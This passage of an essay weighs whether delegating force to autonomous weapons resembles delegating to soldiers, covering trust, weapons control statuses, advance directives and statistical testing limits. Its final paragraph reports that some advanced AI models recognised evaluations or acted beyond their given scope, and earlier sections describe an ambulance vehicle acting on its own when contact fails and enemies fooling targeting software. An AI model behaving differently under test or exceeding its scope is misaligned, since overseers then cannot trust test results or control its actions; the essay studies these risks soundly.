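But this trust is limited. An engineer can commit herself to building a gun that recognises trucks at 800 metres. She has never heard of the bridge, and unlike the lieutenant, she can't respond that afternoon to the fact that the captain is counting on her about a bus. If the weapon behaves in ways its makers could not predict, even their complete honesty gives the captain no assurance about that behaviour.

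### Trust and control as rival ways to frame the problem

People who build military AI mostly talk about trust, while people who want to regulate it mostly talk about control. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar, thinks these two vocabularies may conflict. In *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence*, a summary of his 2022 article, he says builders aim to make the user's trust match what the system can do. One formal model treats this as a contract in which the human needs the AI to do a specific thing in specific circumstances, such as classify a target as military or civilian, and her trust is warranted if the AI can do so. Accepting such an arrangement means accepting some uncertainty. The aim in the UN talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, is to guarantee certain behaviour, and McFarland finds the idea of relying on trust almost absent there.

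Management researchers have two theories of how trust and control interact between people. In one, they are substitutes, so more trust allows less control, while in the other they support each other. The captain's history with her sergeant fits both theories.

McFarland proposes that the law should set limits without intruding too far into how a system meets them, and that designers should make sure operators never have to trust a system beyond those limits. This is close to mission command, with the law as the superior. It works well for limits such as an area or a time, but the duty to spare civilians applies everywhere inside the area, at every moment. The bus stalls on the bridge, well within the gun's permitted arc, so a captain who needs to trust the gun only inside the limits still needs to trust it about the bus. McFarland partly anticipates this difficulty when he says that lawyers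 would have to state legal limits in terms that suit the way people trust machines. Nobody has yet done this for the duty to weigh civilian harm against military gain.

Balis and O'Neill keep the word "trust" but redefine it to leave out intention and morality. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that there can be no trust without the possibility of betrayal. Their better idea is that a commander needs separate kinds of confidence in the system's purpose, in its inputs, process and outputs, and in the organisation around it. They think the organisation is the hardest part. The captain's gun may be excellent but still rely on last month's map of the village because headquarters forgot to update it.

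### Confidence within bounds: a casualty evacuation

Another approach to the question of trust is to consider each principle of mission command separately and judge whether it applies to machines. Bunker (2020) rated the U.S. Army's principles this way in *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*. His publisher, AUSA, an association that supports the Army, quotes his view that machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice." Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) revised his ratings in *Meaningful Human Command*. They want to replace "meaningful human control" with a relationship in which a commander gives a machine her intent and lets it act within bounds.

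| Principle | Does it apply to machines? Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Hepworth and colleagues conclude that the four principles Bunker thought applied only partly now apply, and that only mutual trust still does not. They replace mutual trust with the confidence a commander develops in a system that has been reliable and that humans continue to oversee.

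They base the new ratings largely on an invented story. An unconscious soldier beside a burning vehicle needs surgery. Enemy air defences keep helicopters away, so the commander sends him to hospital in an unmanned ground vehicle. She explains the task aloud, and the vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one, and a slow, well-hidden one. She picks the second and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed and to notify her with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. The vehicle repeats the mission back to her and leaves. When it raises more dust than expected, it slows down, which adds 2 or 3 per cent. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's request for guidance doesn't get through, so it takes the detour on its own. The commander hears about it partway through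 and approves.

The story makes clear what Hepworth and colleagues have in mind, but they chose its ending, so it can't show that a machine would behave this way. Elsewhere in the chapter, they say that researchers have neither defined nor measured a machine's side of shared understanding. That is hard to reconcile with a "yes" for the principle.

The crucial moment also comes when the vehicle passes the point at which it was supposed to consult the commander. Until then, she could rely on it to stay within 5 per cent. Once the radio fails, she depends on how it ranks saving the man, staying hidden and waiting for permission. Roff and Danks call knowledge of such priorities thick trust. Confidence within bounds therefore doesn't cover the part of the story that most resembles disciplined initiative. It also matters that the vehicle is an ambulance, because an armed vehicle that relaxed its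 constraints in a radio dead zone would be alarming. Miller's commander programs her weapon to *stop* attacking when it loses contact.

The commander's choice isn't much evidence of confidence either. She had no helicopter, and a conventional evacuation would have taken more soldiers out of the fight. Devitt (2018) suggests treating reliance as a measure of risk aversion, with trustworthiness as only one part of it. A commander may have serious doubts about a machine and still rely on it because every alternative is worse.

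Hepworth and colleagues deny that a commander and a machine can have mutual trust, mainly because the machine can't trust the commander. This objection is different from D3 and less serious. A lieutenant who doesn't trust his captain may hide bad news or wait for orders because he is afraid she will blame him. A machine has no such fear, so it can report its own failure and act on its instructions without trusting anyone. The captain's problem is that the machine lacks whatever would make it deserve her trust.

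### What a dog handler knows

Armies already give dangerous tasks to animals that can't explain their actions. Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that people who work with opaque and somewhat unpredictable AI should think of themselves as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs.

He begins with research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that ordinary people use words for trust to mean four things: that somebody is reliable, capable, sincere or ethical. The first two make up performance trust and the others moral trust. A single score for trustworthiness hides conflicts between these qualities. For example, software that holds back near civilians is less reliable at striking but more ethical.

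Wood argues that a handler is familiar with her dog. She can't see into its mind, but she can sense when conditions are likely to make it misbehave. Training shapes how a dog does a task as well as which tasks it can do. A hunting retriever and a guide dog will both fetch, but the retriever bolts off while the guide dog first makes sure that its owner is safe. The handler knows which sort she has because she was there when it learned. Wood therefore wants AI handlers present while engineers train the system. They should see its data and its mistakes, and should try to trick it or break it. In the field, they would decide whether to let it act on its own and would answer for the result.

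This proposal is more specific than most for building trust, and it would address much of Roff and Danks's complaint in T4. It also means the captain is delegating to a person again. She can trust the handler in the full sense, while he relies on the machine. This arrangement holds as long as he can call the machine off; after that, the quality of his judgement depends on the accuracy of his forecast.

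Wood's case for gut feeling is weakest on prediction. He says that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, though the psychologist knows more about why animals behave as they do. In a footnote he concedes that owners are not always as successful at predicting what the animal will do. Familiarity can therefore raise trust without an equal gain in accuracy, which would be dangerous in a weapon's handler. Wood accepts that some technical knowledge is also necessary. He offers no study comparing the predictions of people who helped train an AI system with those of people who only read its test results, though his case depends on one.

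It is also unclear what the feeling would respond to. A frightened dog usually looks frightened. Wood says that pilots and tank commanders sense when something is off in a machine, but they often have vibrations and noises to go on. A gun that misclassifies a bus as an armoured vehicle may turn towards it as smoothly as towards anything else. Wood recognises that handlers would need to look for different cues, since AI fails through bad data, programming errors and enemy interference rather than fear or frenzy, but he doesn't say what those cues would be.

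Soldiers' attachment to machines is another difficulty. Wood cites a report of a bomb disposal soldier who tearfully brought a wrecked robot to the repair shop and asked the staff to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Another ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover one. People can feel loyalty towards machines, and it can get them killed. They can also misunderstand why a machine behaves as it does. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that follows the platoon sergeant everywhere, as if it were fond of him, because of a quirk in how its software weights familiar data. A soldier who believed in the fondness would be wrong about the cause, and would mispredict what the vehicle does next. Wood wants handlers to see the system as a collaborator whether or not it is really an agent, and also to understand that it isn't one. Some people could probably manage both, but it would be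 hard for a tired soldier.

### Copies and updates

A dog is one animal, and it is much the same animal on Tuesday as on Monday. Software differs on both counts.

Copying helps the handler at first. What he learns about one gun applies to every gun running the same program, whereas a handler who changes dogs has to start again. To reduce the problem of attachment, Wood would pair the handler with a program and load it into a vehicle before each mission, so that losing the vehicle wouldn't mean losing the partner. But copies also share their faults, and Wood notes that networked systems can spread a failure across many platforms. If one gun fires on a bus, every captain with the same gun has a reason to switch hers off, whereas the army learns only about one dog when that dog bites a child. And if an army buys thousands of guns, very few of their handlers can have been present when engineers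 trained the program.

Updates are worse for the model. An engineer who corrects how the gun recognises buses may also change how it treats ambulances, though the gun will look the same. The handler's feel for it is then based on the old program. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust "naïve" when it rests only on the assumption that the future will resemble the past, and an update removes the support for even that assumption. An army could limit the damage by updating rarely, telling handlers what has changed, and giving them time to try to break the new version before they take it anywhere. Each of these measures has a drawback, because the enemy's tricks also change and a slow update leaves a known weakness in place. Roff and Danks's second remedy, training with the whole unit, has the same problem, because a platoon that has exercised with a machine for six months still needs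 to know whether an update has changed how it behaves.

### Machines that give reasons

A working dog can't say why it stopped at a doorway, but some AI systems can produce reasons for what they do, and developers can train them to favour some kinds of action over others. Hepworth and colleagues propose shaping a machine's constraints and preferences to match the ethical, legal and doctrinal considerations that guide the commander. Thick trust needs a stable set of priorities and an account of them that the captain can understand, and such a machine would seem to offer both.

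On one philosophical theory, a machine can be trustworthy even though it has no good will. According to *Beyond the algorithm*, Simion and Kelp hold that being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an artefact gets its obligations from what its designers intended and from its history of successful performance. But this theory takes the artefact's function for granted. A landmine designed to explode under anyone who steps on it would count as trustworthy, because it has a very strong disposition to do so and a long history of success. To earn a commander's trust, a machine must be disposed to spare civilians as well as to stop the enemy.

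When the lieutenant says he held fire because of the passengers, the captain takes his word for it, partly because she thinks he is sincere. Wood finds sincerity the hardest of Malle and Ullman's four meanings to apply to AI, since it is unclear how a machine could be sincere at all. He adds that an AI's explanations could create a false sense of security and dull a handler's intuitions, and that users who judge some of them wrong or misleading may trust the system less than if it had given none. People give false reasons too, as Wong and Gerras found, but the captain has a lifetime of practice at spotting people's excuses and no practice at spotting a machine's.

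She would therefore need evidence that the stated reasons match the behaviour. If the gun reports that it held fire because of the passengers, testers can show it the same scene with an empty bus. It should then fire on the soldiers behind the bus, but still hold fire if testers only repaint the full bus. Testers could also give two groups of handlers the gun's past record, give one group its stated priorities as well, and ask both to predict what it will do in scenes neither group has seen. If the group with the priorities does clearly better, the explanations help predict behaviour in new situations, but if it does no better, they add nothing useful to the record. The scenes should include cases where two priorities conflict and cases where an enemy has tried to make one look like the other, and testers should repeat the work after each update.

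A gun that passed would undermine a good part of D3. It would have dispositions that serve some of the functions of values, and the captain would know them well enough to predict what it would do about a bus that nobody had mentioned. On Roff and Danks's terms, she could trust it. Baier and Hawley would still say that she only relied on it, and they would have a point with practical consequences. If the captain learns at noon that a school is evacuating across the river, she can radio the lieutenant and ask him to look after the children, and he can give her his word. He may never have thought about school buses before, but he has now made a commitment that he will treat as his own when something else unexpected happens. She can type the same request into the gun, but whether it does what she meant depends on how the new instruction combines with its training, and she would need more tests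 to find out.

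## The argument that both are delegation within set limits

A defender of the likeness argument can grant that the lieutenant gives his word about the school bus and that the gun can't. She can reply that armies have never made delegation depend on such promises. In her view, delegated force is acceptable because of the limits a commander puts on it, and a machine can keep limits. The argument from L1 and L2 to L3 never claimed that limits are enough, so it needs another premise:

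- C1. Commanders control their subordinates' use of force by setting limits, not by approving each shot.
- C2. That control is enough to make the delegation legitimate.
- C3. Commanders can set the same limits for a machine, which can keep them at least as well as a person.
- C4. So delegating force to a machine doesn't differ in kind from delegating it to a person.

C1 to C3 show only that both kinds of delegation can be legitimate for the same reason, and the two kinds might still differ in other ways. But most people on this side of the dispute care mainly about legitimacy, so C4 is fair if "in kind" means "in what makes delegation legitimate".

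### Hold, tight and free

C1 is hard to deny for air defence. A missile crew may have seconds to act, so its commander gives it a weapons control status in advance and lets it fire within that. The American Mind's *Machines Under Command*, an article from a magazine of the Claremont Institute, a conservative American think tank, bases the whole likeness argument on this practice. It defines the three statuses as follows:

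- Weapons hold: a unit may fire only in self-defence or on a specific order.
- Weapons tight: it may fire only at targets "positively identified as hostile".
- Weapons free: it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

The commander chooses a status to suit the mission, the threat and the surroundings, and can give neighbouring units different statuses. She exercises her judgement mainly in making that choice, and the crew doesn't ask her again before firing each missile.

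The move from tight to free reverses the benefit of the doubt. Suppose a crew guarding a coast sees four vessels, has no specific order about any of them, and isn't under attack. The definitions give these answers to whether it may fire:

| What the crew sees | Hold | Tight | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enemy missile boat | No | Yes | Yes |
| A ship nobody can identify | No | No | Yes |
| A friendly ship whose identification signal has failed | No | No | Yes |
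| A trawler that is plainly fishing | No | No | Yes by the wording, no under the law of war |

The statuses include no exception for civilians, because a human crew already knows that it may not sink a fishing boat like the trawler, whatever the status. An engineer who programs a machine has to write in that exception and every other one that crews know without being told.

### One weapon in the Taiwan Strait and in Tehran

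The American Mind describes two hypothetical uses of the same autonomous system. In the first, it attacks warships in the Taiwan Strait during a declared conflict. The targets are large and clearly military, there is little civilian traffic, and enemy missiles arrive faster than any operator can react. Weapons tight or weapons free would be defensible, on the same grounds as for a human crew. In the second, it operates in central Tehran, where fighters and civilians share the streets. It should then be under weapons hold, with a person authorising each attack. The objection that machines can't tell a threat from a bystander therefore applies only where the two are hard to tell apart, and there the commander would already have chosen the strictest status.

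The arithmetic of false alarms supports this reasoning. Suppose the system recognises 99 per cent of enemy targets and mistakes 1 per cent of everything else for an enemy. If 90 of every 100 vessels in the strait are enemy warships, it will pick out about 89 of them and 0.1 harmless vessels, so roughly one attack in 900 will be a mistake. If only one vehicle in 100 in Tehran is military, it will pick out 0.99 military vehicles and 0.99 civilian ones for every 100 it sees, so half its attacks will hit civilians, even though it is equally accurate in both places. A human crew with the same error rates would do just as badly in Tehran, which is one reason to treat people and machines alike.

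The example has weaknesses. The system's low error rate in the Taiwan Strait depends on merchant ships having left, since the strait is one of the world's busiest shipping lanes in peacetime, and an enemy could hide launchers among the ships that stayed. In the Tehran case, The American Mind takes "weapons hold" to mean that a person approves every attack, but the definition also allows fire in self-defence. That exception protects a soldier's life, but somebody would have to decide whether a machine gets it at all, and whether a boy throwing stones at a robot would trigger it.

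The comparison with people also fails in Tehran. Soldiers in an infantry platoon fighting there would identify targets and fire on their own judgement, under their rules of engagement, without waiting for someone to authorise each shot. The American Mind's scheme therefore gives soldiers more freedom than a machine in the same streets. This may be only a difference of degree, if soldiers are better at telling people apart and machines could catch up. But it means a commander can't give the machine the same status as a platoon.

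Many places fall somewhere between an empty wartime strait and a crowded capital, and how crowded they are changes during the day. The captain might reasonably put the gun at the bridge under weapons tight in the morning, when only army trucks use the road. Once the bus arrives, weapons hold would be right. The lieutenant would become more careful without a new order, but somebody has to be watching to change the gun's status.

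The American Mind makes the better point that a weapons control status is a decision "with a name and an owner", so a commander who sets an autonomous system to weapons free is responsible for the consequences, as she would be with a human crew. The article adds that anyone who doesn't trust commanders to choose a machine's status should explain why commanders may choose one for soldiers. This answers people who distrust commanders, but not people who distrust the machine, which can misapply even a sensible status.

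### Limits set in advance

Wood (2026), in a separate paper from the one on dog handlers, argues that control does not require anyone to watch the weapon. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Human control of the policy loop is what matters to him.

Commanders can limit what a weapon attacks in several ways. A weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that switches itself off after an hour can't attack anything the next day. The commander also chooses where and when to use it. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander shouldn't use it near a building site, and in farming country she might use it only at night, when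 farmers have gone home. She can also adjust the targeting parameters, for example by loading a list of markings the weapon must not strike, raising the confidence it needs before attacking, or requiring all its sensors to agree. Requiring agreement helps less than it seems to, because a bulldozer is heavy, loud and made of metal, and may fool all the sensors at once.

If the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the commander was still in control, just as a soldier controls a grenade he throws into a building where civilians might be hiding. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes control a low standard. Wood accepts that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his rifle but is still guilty of gross negligence. C2 therefore requires more than control in this sense, and Wood wants deployers to know what errors their weapon makes and to act on that knowledge.

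*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), written by former U.S. deputy secretary of defense Robert Work for CNAS, a Washington think tank, sets a similar test. Work holds that a weapon may select its own targets as long as a person has deliberately decided to make a lawful attack and the weapon is carrying out that decision. He describes a bomb the United States used in Iraq in 2003 that releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles. Each munition finds its own target within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

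Wood only partly supports the likeness argument, because he insists that these systems are not agents and decide nothing. If a soldier wants every armoured vehicle in a map square destroyed and sends a weapon to do it, Wood regards the weapon as an extension of that soldier's will. Nobody would describe the lieutenant that way. He makes his own decision when he blocks the ford, and if he murders a prisoner, the captain may share the blame but she hasn't killed anyone. On Wood's view, using an autonomous weapon is more like throwing a grenade than giving an order. This supports much of C3 but counts against C4.

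Wood worries more about software that recommends targets to people. Someone who gets used to approving its suggestions may stop deciding anything. Wood calls this "will-offloading". It is a problem for weapons hold in Tehran, because the safeguard there is a person who approves each attack.

Kate Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive" for weapons that act too fast, too slowly or in too many places for anyone to follow. The idea comes from the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would state what an autonomous system may do once she can no longer intervene. She would prepare the directive with lawyers and technical experts, using simulations that slow down a cyber defence system, or speed up an undersea drone, until a person can follow each decision.

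The directive would describe the system and its weaknesses, the conditions it is fit for, the missions it may carry out, and the law that applies. It would also record the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which functions, the safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and what records the machine must keep. Devitt adds a condition from medical consent: the person signing must have had the relevant facts. A commander who had heard only the manufacturer's favourable claims would not be properly responsible for the result. Devitt argues only that any justified use of such weapons should be covered by a directive, not that armies should use them.

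Devitt acknowledges plenty of evidence that care directives often fail to produce the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly near the end of life and nobody can discuss every possibility beforehand. Battle is similarly unpredictable. She answers that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine won't change its mind about the agreement.

The comparison has a further weakness. Doctors, often with a relative who knows the patient, read a care directive at the bedside and work out what she would have wanted, but nobody does this for the machine. The patient also signs only for herself, whereas the passengers on the bus have not agreed to anything.

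### What soldiers add to their orders

Devitt expects orders for machines to differ from orders for people. People need room to interpret their orders so that they can get the job done, while a directive for a machine would spell out many more options and say which ones it may take. She also recalls the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Mission command is supposed to avoid such plans. Armies have been trying for a century and a half to give fewer detailed orders, but those are the orders that suit machines best.

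This weakens C1. The captain's limits didn't cover the ford or the bus, and in both cases she relied on the lieutenant to work out what she wanted. She controls him through both her limits and her intent, and intent can guide only someone who can apply it to cases she didn't foresee.

A similar gap exists within weapons free, which permits fire but doesn't require it. If a crew under that status sees an unidentified ship lowering boats to pick up survivors, the crew will probably hold fire. The commander who chose weapons free was relying on that kind of restraint, whether or not she had thought about it.

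One reply is that an engineer can fill every gap at once by programming the machine to hold fire whenever its instructions don't cover the situation. This is a good rule for the bus, provided the machine can tell that the bus isn't covered. But holding fire can also lead to deaths, because the soldiers walking behind the bus may get across and kill people in the withdrawing battalion. Devitt gives a case where doing nothing is plainly a choice. An autonomous vessel on a secret mission passes a stranded boat carrying its own country's citizens, and it could help them only by revealing its position. The commander would be responsible for the decision whether to help too, so she would have to think of the situation before the vessel sailed.

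### The duty to refuse

According to C2, limits are enough, but they give no protection when the commander who sets them is the criminal. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a soldier who commits a war crime can't use his orders as a defense if they were manifestly unlawful, so he is legally expected to refuse them.

In October 1956 Israeli border police imposed a curfew on several Arab villages, with orders to shoot anyone outdoors after 5 p.m., including labourers who hadn't heard about the curfew. At Kafr Qasim a platoon shot dead nearly fifty people on their way home from work. The court that convicted the killers wrote that a black flag flies over a manifestly unlawful order. Some officers in neighbouring villages had the same orders but let people through. Automated guns set to fire in that area during those hours would have fired in every village.

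The case also shows how unreliable this check is, because the platoon at Kafr Qasim did what it was told. So did some of the junior Australian soldiers whose patrol commanders, according to the Brereton Report, told them to shoot prisoners. Engineers could build a refusal into a machine, such as a rule against firing on unarmed people, whoever gives the order. If the rule worked, it would be more dependable than a frightened young soldier's conscience.

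However, whoever can change the program can remove the refusal from every gun at once. A government that wants its army to fire on a crowd has to get thousands of soldiers to obey, and some may not. With programmed guns, it needs only the few people who control the software. A state could guard against this by requiring officials in separate institutions to approve any change. C2 would still be false as it stands, because the arrangement would depend on those officials' willingness to refuse a change as well as on the limits.

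### The freedom to hold back lawful force

A soldier may also decline to do something that the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, build their case against autonomous weapons on this freedom. These two legal scholars assume, for the sake of argument, that the weapons can follow the law of war as well as soldiers do, or better, and they object anyway. The law permits attacks on enemy soldiers but never requires them. They quote a passage from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which a man jumps out of an enemy trench and runs along the top, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but he had come to shoot "Fascists", and a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. (He also admits that he was a poor shot.)

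A machine that attacked every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that if such machines replaced soldiers, armies might always use all the force the law permits, whereas they now use it selectively. Their argument rests mainly on the fact that a soldier can always choose not to fire, even on a whim, so the person he is aiming at can still hope to be spared. They rely less on compassion because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty.

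Part of this argument depends on how commanders would use the machines. A commander can set limits much tighter than the law's, as a "weapons hold" order does. But she sets them from a distance, for a whole class of targets, and never sees the individual whom a soldier might choose to spare. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that engineers might one day build a machine that shows restraint, and that this would weaken their case, though they see few signs that any state plans to. They point out that its restraint would still follow a script, but that would matter little to a man whose life it saved.

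Shany and Shereshevsky's point about openness remains, but a soldier who may spare a lawful target on a whim may also shoot a prisoner on a whim, and a well-made machine would do neither. They accept that a large enough reduction in suffering could outweigh their objection. However, they offer no way to weigh a small chance of mercy for enemy soldiers against fewer civilian deaths, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely.

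### Deciding who is hostile

C3 holds for limits such as an area or an hour, which an engineer can write down exactly. Applying the limit "positively identified as hostile" first requires a judgement. A ship's signature may show its class but not that its crew is trying to surrender. In Tehran, a man with a rifle could be a soldier, a policeman or a shopkeeper guarding his door, and the answer may depend on what he did a minute ago.

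To put the rule into software, an engineer has to replace "hostile" with something sensors can measure, perhaps a 95 per cent match with a stored signature inside a marked area. The machine may keep to that limit perfectly, but the limit is only a stand-in for the one the commander gave her soldiers. The American Mind makes this substitution in its example of treating every warship with a certain signature as "presumptively hostile", which is a weaker standard than positively identifying an individual ship.

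Soldiers use stand-ins too, such as uniforms. But a soldier knows what a uniform is supposed to indicate, so he has some chance of noticing when it is misleading. Software that learns from examples might get closer to this than software with a fixed threshold, but the commander could then no longer say exactly what limit she had set. She would know it only from how the software had behaved so far. Under Work's principles, people must make the legal determinations in an attack, so someone has to decide in advance who counts as hostile.

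The usual reply is to use machines only where the question is easy to answer. Work describes how American forces have done this. Captor, a submarine-hunting mine, lay in deep water where there were no civilians, ignored surface ships, and didn't threaten friendly submarines because their crews knew where the minefields were. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed LOCAAS, a small flying weapon that could travel up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles for mobile missile launchers. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never put it into service because they thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially over larger areas or longer searches.

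The reply is sound, but it greatly narrows the argument that the two kinds of delegation are alike. The machine needs little judgement in these cases because the setting calls for little. The captain can also assign the lieutenant a bridge with a village beside it, where more judgement is needed.

Another reply is that people also misjudge who is hostile. Work cites an analysis of the war in Afghanistan that found that mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and that people made most of those mistakes. In 1988 the overloaded crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, adds that machines don't get tired or hungry and don't act from rage or revenge.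 He also notes that an uncrewed aircraft can often circle for longer before anyone has to decide.

These points set a realistic standard, since a machine needs to do better than actual soldiers, not ideal ones. But the Afghan figures don't show that machines would have done better. If people made most of the identifications, one would expect them to make most of the mistakes. Deptula mostly describes what properly designed systems could do, and he gives no error rates. He also argues that autonomous weapons can't be indiscriminate because by definition they select their targets. That doesn't follow, since a gun that picks out buses is also selecting targets.

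### A soldier without a conscience

Comparisons in this debate often set a good soldier against a crude machine, or a perfect machine against an exhausted soldier. Suppose instead that the captain can leave the bridge to either the gun or a soldier who is exactly as reliable. In a hundred exercises, the two have kept to the same limits equally well and made the same number of mistakes. The soldier isn't cruel, but he has no conscience. He feels nothing about the people he shoots, and he would fire on a crowd as readily as on a tank if the captain ordered it. She has to decide whether she still has any reason to prefer him to the gun.

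If she has none, C2 is right, and she should probably choose the gun, because it can't be killed. But then she must also be willing to exchange her lieutenant for this soldier if their records match, which few officers would accept.

She might prefer the soldier because a court can punish him. In that case, she objects to the gun because of the responsibility gap, and a law that held an official responsible for what the gun does would address much of her objection.

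Or she might prefer him because none of the hundred exercises included a bus. He knows what a bus is and can work out what she would want him to do, even if he doesn't care about the passengers. In that case the two were equally reliable only in the situations the exercises covered. She values his understanding, which a better machine might also have, so the difference is one of degree.

This soldier will never refuse, so anyone in his sights who hopes for mercy is mistaken. A reader persuaded by Shany and Shereshevsky might say that he is at least a human being who could refuse. But anyone who prefers him to the gun, knowing that he never will, must think that a person should do the killing even when it makes no difference to who dies. That would be a difference in kind, but it would not support the argument from D1 to D4, which depends on trust. The soldier has no good will towards anyone,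 so the captain can't trust him in Baier's sense any more than she can trust the gun.

Many people would be uneasy about leaving the bridge to either of them. This is the worst answer for C2, because it implies that limits were never enough for human soldiers, and that armies have depended on conscience to prevent some of the harm that limits allow. People who give this answer still have to show that conscience prevents more harm than anger and fear cause, and Kafr Qasim provides evidence on both sides. Their unease should also vary with the task. On a stretch of river with no village or crossing, where only the enemy has any reason to come, the captain would lose little by posting either the soldier without a conscience or the gun.

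## What testing and supervision can show about an autonomous weapon

If a commander can't rely on a machine's conscience or its word, she has to rely on tests before the task and supervision during it. But a gun that made no mistakes in a hundred exercises might still fail about three times in every hundred. According to L2, commanders can verify a machine's limits as they verify a person's. That is true of some limits, but evidence about others is much harder to get than it first appears.

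### From the test range to an assurance case

Suppose the army wants to post the mast-mounted gun at bridges like the captain's. Engineers first test the parts, such as the cameras and the motor that turns the mounting. They run the recognition software on stored images and simulated scenes, then drive real vehicles past the gun on a range. Next, ordinary soldiers use it in an exercise, because the people who built it won't make the mistakes a tired private makes. If that goes well, the army issues a few guns and watches how they perform before it buys more.

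Tate describes fielding a system as a series of decisions, each of which needs its own assurance case. An officer who allows live firing on a closed range needs evidence that the gun won't hit the range staff, while one who approves it for bridges also needs evidence about buses, villagers and enemy tricks. The confidence each officer should demand depends on what could go wrong and what the army stands to gain.

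Some claims in an assurance case can be much easier to check than others. An inspector can check the steel stop on the gun's mounting in an afternoon. But inspection can't establish that the gun will fire only on enemy vehicles, so testers have to count how often it gets this right. They also have to test how often an operator stops it in time when it gets this wrong. L2 is therefore safest for limits that engineers can build into the hardware.

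Tests of people working with machines can mislead. Tate cites AI systems for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary clinical use, detection rates did not improve, costs rose, and some patients did worse. One explanation is that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. An operator on a test range expects the testers to try something, so she is probably more alert than she would be in her third week at a quiet bridge.

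### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the gun fails in a fraction *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it passes *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, a long clean record would be very unlikely, so testers who see one can rule out large values of *p*. By the usual standard, they rule out any value that would have given a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest failure rate they can't rule out is the one that satisfies

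(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so when *p* is small the answer is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The gun's true failure rate may be far below the upper bound. After 300 trials without a failure, the gun may even be perfect, but the testers have no grounds for saying that it is. If it fails once in the 300 trials, the bound rises to about 1.6 per cent.

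Whether 1 per cent is good enough depends on how many harmless vehicles the gun encounters. If 200 pass the bridge each day and the gun fires on 1 per cent of them, it attacks two a day. At 1 in 10,000 it would attack one about every fifty days, which would still kill many civilians over a long war. A range crew running 20 trials a day would need more than four years to show that the rate was even that low. A computer could run 30,000 simulated scenes overnight, but a simulated bus behaves as its programmer thought a bus would. Somebody has to check the simulation against real buses, which requires more trials on the range.

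The trials also have to be independent. If testers film ten scenes and show the gun each of them thirty times, they have 300 results but not much more evidence than ten trials would give. After ten trials without a failure, they still can't rule out a failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

### Conditions nobody tested

The rule of three applies only if the gun will meet the same mixture of situations in use as in testing. Suppose the gun handles trucks perfectly but fires on every bus, and one test scene in a thousand includes a bus. There is a 74 per cent chance that 300 randomly chosen scenes include no bus, so the gun would probably pass. At a bridge on a bus route, where buses are more common than in the test scenes, it would kill people on the first day, even if the test was run honestly and the arithmetic was correct.

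In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a study for the think tank CNAS, Scharre (2016) uses "brittleness" to mean that an autonomous system does exactly what it is programmed to do, whether or not that suits the situation, and may fail badly outside the conditions its makers had in mind. Fudzilla, a technology news site, quotes an official named Simpson who said a military algorithm was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" and attributed this to brittleness. The site is a weak source and the figure is loose, but the explanation is plausible, because software trained mostly on images from one vantage point may do poorly on images from another.

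An enemy can also create unfamiliar situations on purpose, as in Danks's example of the taped stop sign. A pattern of paint that fools the gun might turn up by chance on one vehicle in a million, too rarely for any affordable set of trials to find it. An enemy who finds it can paint it on every truck he has. A failure rate measured on a range is an average over situations that weren't chosen to cause failures, so the captain can't use it to predict how the gun will do against somebody who is trying to beat it. Testers can hire people to play the enemy and look for such tricks, which is worth doing, but this shows only what those people found in the time they had.

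An update can invalidate both the test results and a handler's sense of how the gun behaves. If engineers retrain the recognition program, the 300 clean trials were of a different program. Engineers may be able to show that a change to the radio software can't affect targeting, in which case the old results still count. This is much harder to show for a change to the part that distinguishes trucks from buses, so the army should usually start counting trials again. In 2025 and 2026, testers found that some advanced general-purpose AI models could recognise when they were being evaluated, or acted beyond the scope they had been given. Either behaviour makes good test results harder to interpret, though this evidence doesn't come from the software in fielded weapons.

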